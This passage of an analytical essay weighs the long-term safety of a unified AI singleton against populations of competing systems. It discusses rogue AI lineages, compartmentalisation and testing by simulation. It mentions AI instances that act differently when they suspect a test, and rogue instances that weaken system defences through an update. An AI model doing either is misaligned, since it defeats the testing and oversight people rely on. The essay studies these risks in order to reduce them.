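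For example, a singleton with a 1 in 10,000 chance of fatal failure each year would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. For a 90 per cent chance, its yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 10 million. If 100 separate institutions each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing in any year, and their failures were independent, the chance of all 100 failing in the same year would be 1 in 10<sup>200</sup>. As long as the survivors replace those that fail, a group of much less reliable institutions can therefore outlast a very reliable singleton, although a flaw common to all 100 would remove most of this advantage.

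Biologists have debated a natural population of one, the Earth's biosphere, for decades. According to the Gaia hypothesis, life helps to keep the Earth habitable. Critics object that natural selection could not have made the biosphere good at this, because there is only one. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* defends the objection, arguing that without a population, a biosphere can change, but not through Darwinian selection. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) replies that the hypothesis would make sense if biologists extended natural selection to cover differences in how long things persist, as well as in how much they reproduce.

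Even on Doolittle's broader definition, survival alone would not show that a system had become better at surviving. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* explains that if many biospheres existed and most died, any observers would find themselves on one that had lasted, whether through good defences or luck. A singleton's long record of safety could mislead its members in the same way. The paper adds that a tendency to improve needs some mechanism inside the system, such as selection among its parts. Selection is an awkward solution for a unified AI system, because it is also how a rogue lineage would arise.

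Nick Bostrom raises a related worry in *What is a Singleton?* (2005): "All the eggs are in one basket." When a country adopts a ruinous policy, other countries can overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its people an example to follow. A bad singleton would have none of these correctives. But Bostrom also thinks a singleton could prevent harmful kinds of evolution by changing which traits succeed. That would be difficult in a world of competing AI populations, so having rivals makes it easier to recover from one system's fatal failure but may make rogue lineages more common.

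A singleton might also get worse with age. Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* argues that systems of many competitors, such as industries, tend to improve, while single organisms, empires and large computer programs tend to decay. Each change to a program makes its parts depend on one another in new ways, until further changes become so expensive that the owners replace it. Digital error correction does not prevent this, because the changes are deliberate. The evidence is mixed, since older firms grow more slowly than young ones but don't seem to go out of business at a higher rate.

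### Can a singleton improve without dying?

Evolution removes fatal flaws only through the deaths they cause, but designers can look for a failure before it happens. If they can find most fatal failures this way, the argument from a population of one is much weaker. If a singleton's yearly risk begins at 1 in 10,000 and halves every century, its total risk over all future time is only about 2 per cent.

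Simulation could replace the missing population. Designers could run thousands of small copies of the system, let some fail and keep the designs that survive. This assumes that the simulation includes whatever would cause the real failure, and that the AI instances don't behave differently when they suspect a test. Testers would also need about three million runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than one run in a million. If Crawley and Tanaka are right about thresholds, the simulated populations must also be about as large as the real one, because a failure that needs 463 agents will never appear in a test with 16.

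Dividing the system into compartments would limit how far a failure could spread. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies and regional diversity within itself. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, compartments of fewer than 463 agents would keep any rogue group too small to grow, as long as it could not reach the other compartments. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that quite different models can make the same wrong decision if they all rely on the same corrupted data, so compartments would need separate sources of information as well as separate machines. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues are uncertain whether a computer attack could cause worldwide problems in a highly centralised world that a less centralised one would avoid.

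Small failures can reveal the risk of large ones. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is also one of a kind. During tests in September 2008, an electrical fault damaged it and released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, reports that the helium flow was well above that of the worst credible accident in an earlier analysis. Engineers revised the analysis and improved the protection, which made the machine safer. This was possible only because the accident was survivable and the people who studied it were not part of the machine. A singleton might have no such outsiders to investigate its failures.

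The nuclear industry has learned from small failures for longer. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes a database of common-cause failures at American nuclear plants. Analysts now leave out events from before 1997 because the number of failures had fallen so much since 1980. The decline is encouraging, but the events came from many reactors, and a singleton could learn only from its own failures. This approach also depends on large failures having causes similar to those of small ones, and a flaw that stayed hidden until it affected every instance at once would give no warning.

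The system could also improve its defences while it runs. Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to adapt each time it notices a mistake. The immune system does something similar within a single body. After an infection, certain immune cells mutate their antibody genes, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to the pathogen multiply. A person can therefore become immune to a disease without anyone dying of it. The process is also risky, because these cells can give rise to follicular lymphoma.

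An AI system could test a new defence on a few instances before it updated the rest, which no body can do with its cells. For this to work, the system must detect its mistakes before they become fatal, and its repairs must remove flaws faster than they add new ones. The instances that approve the repairs must also still be loyal, because a rogue lineage among them could weaken the whole system's defences with a single update.
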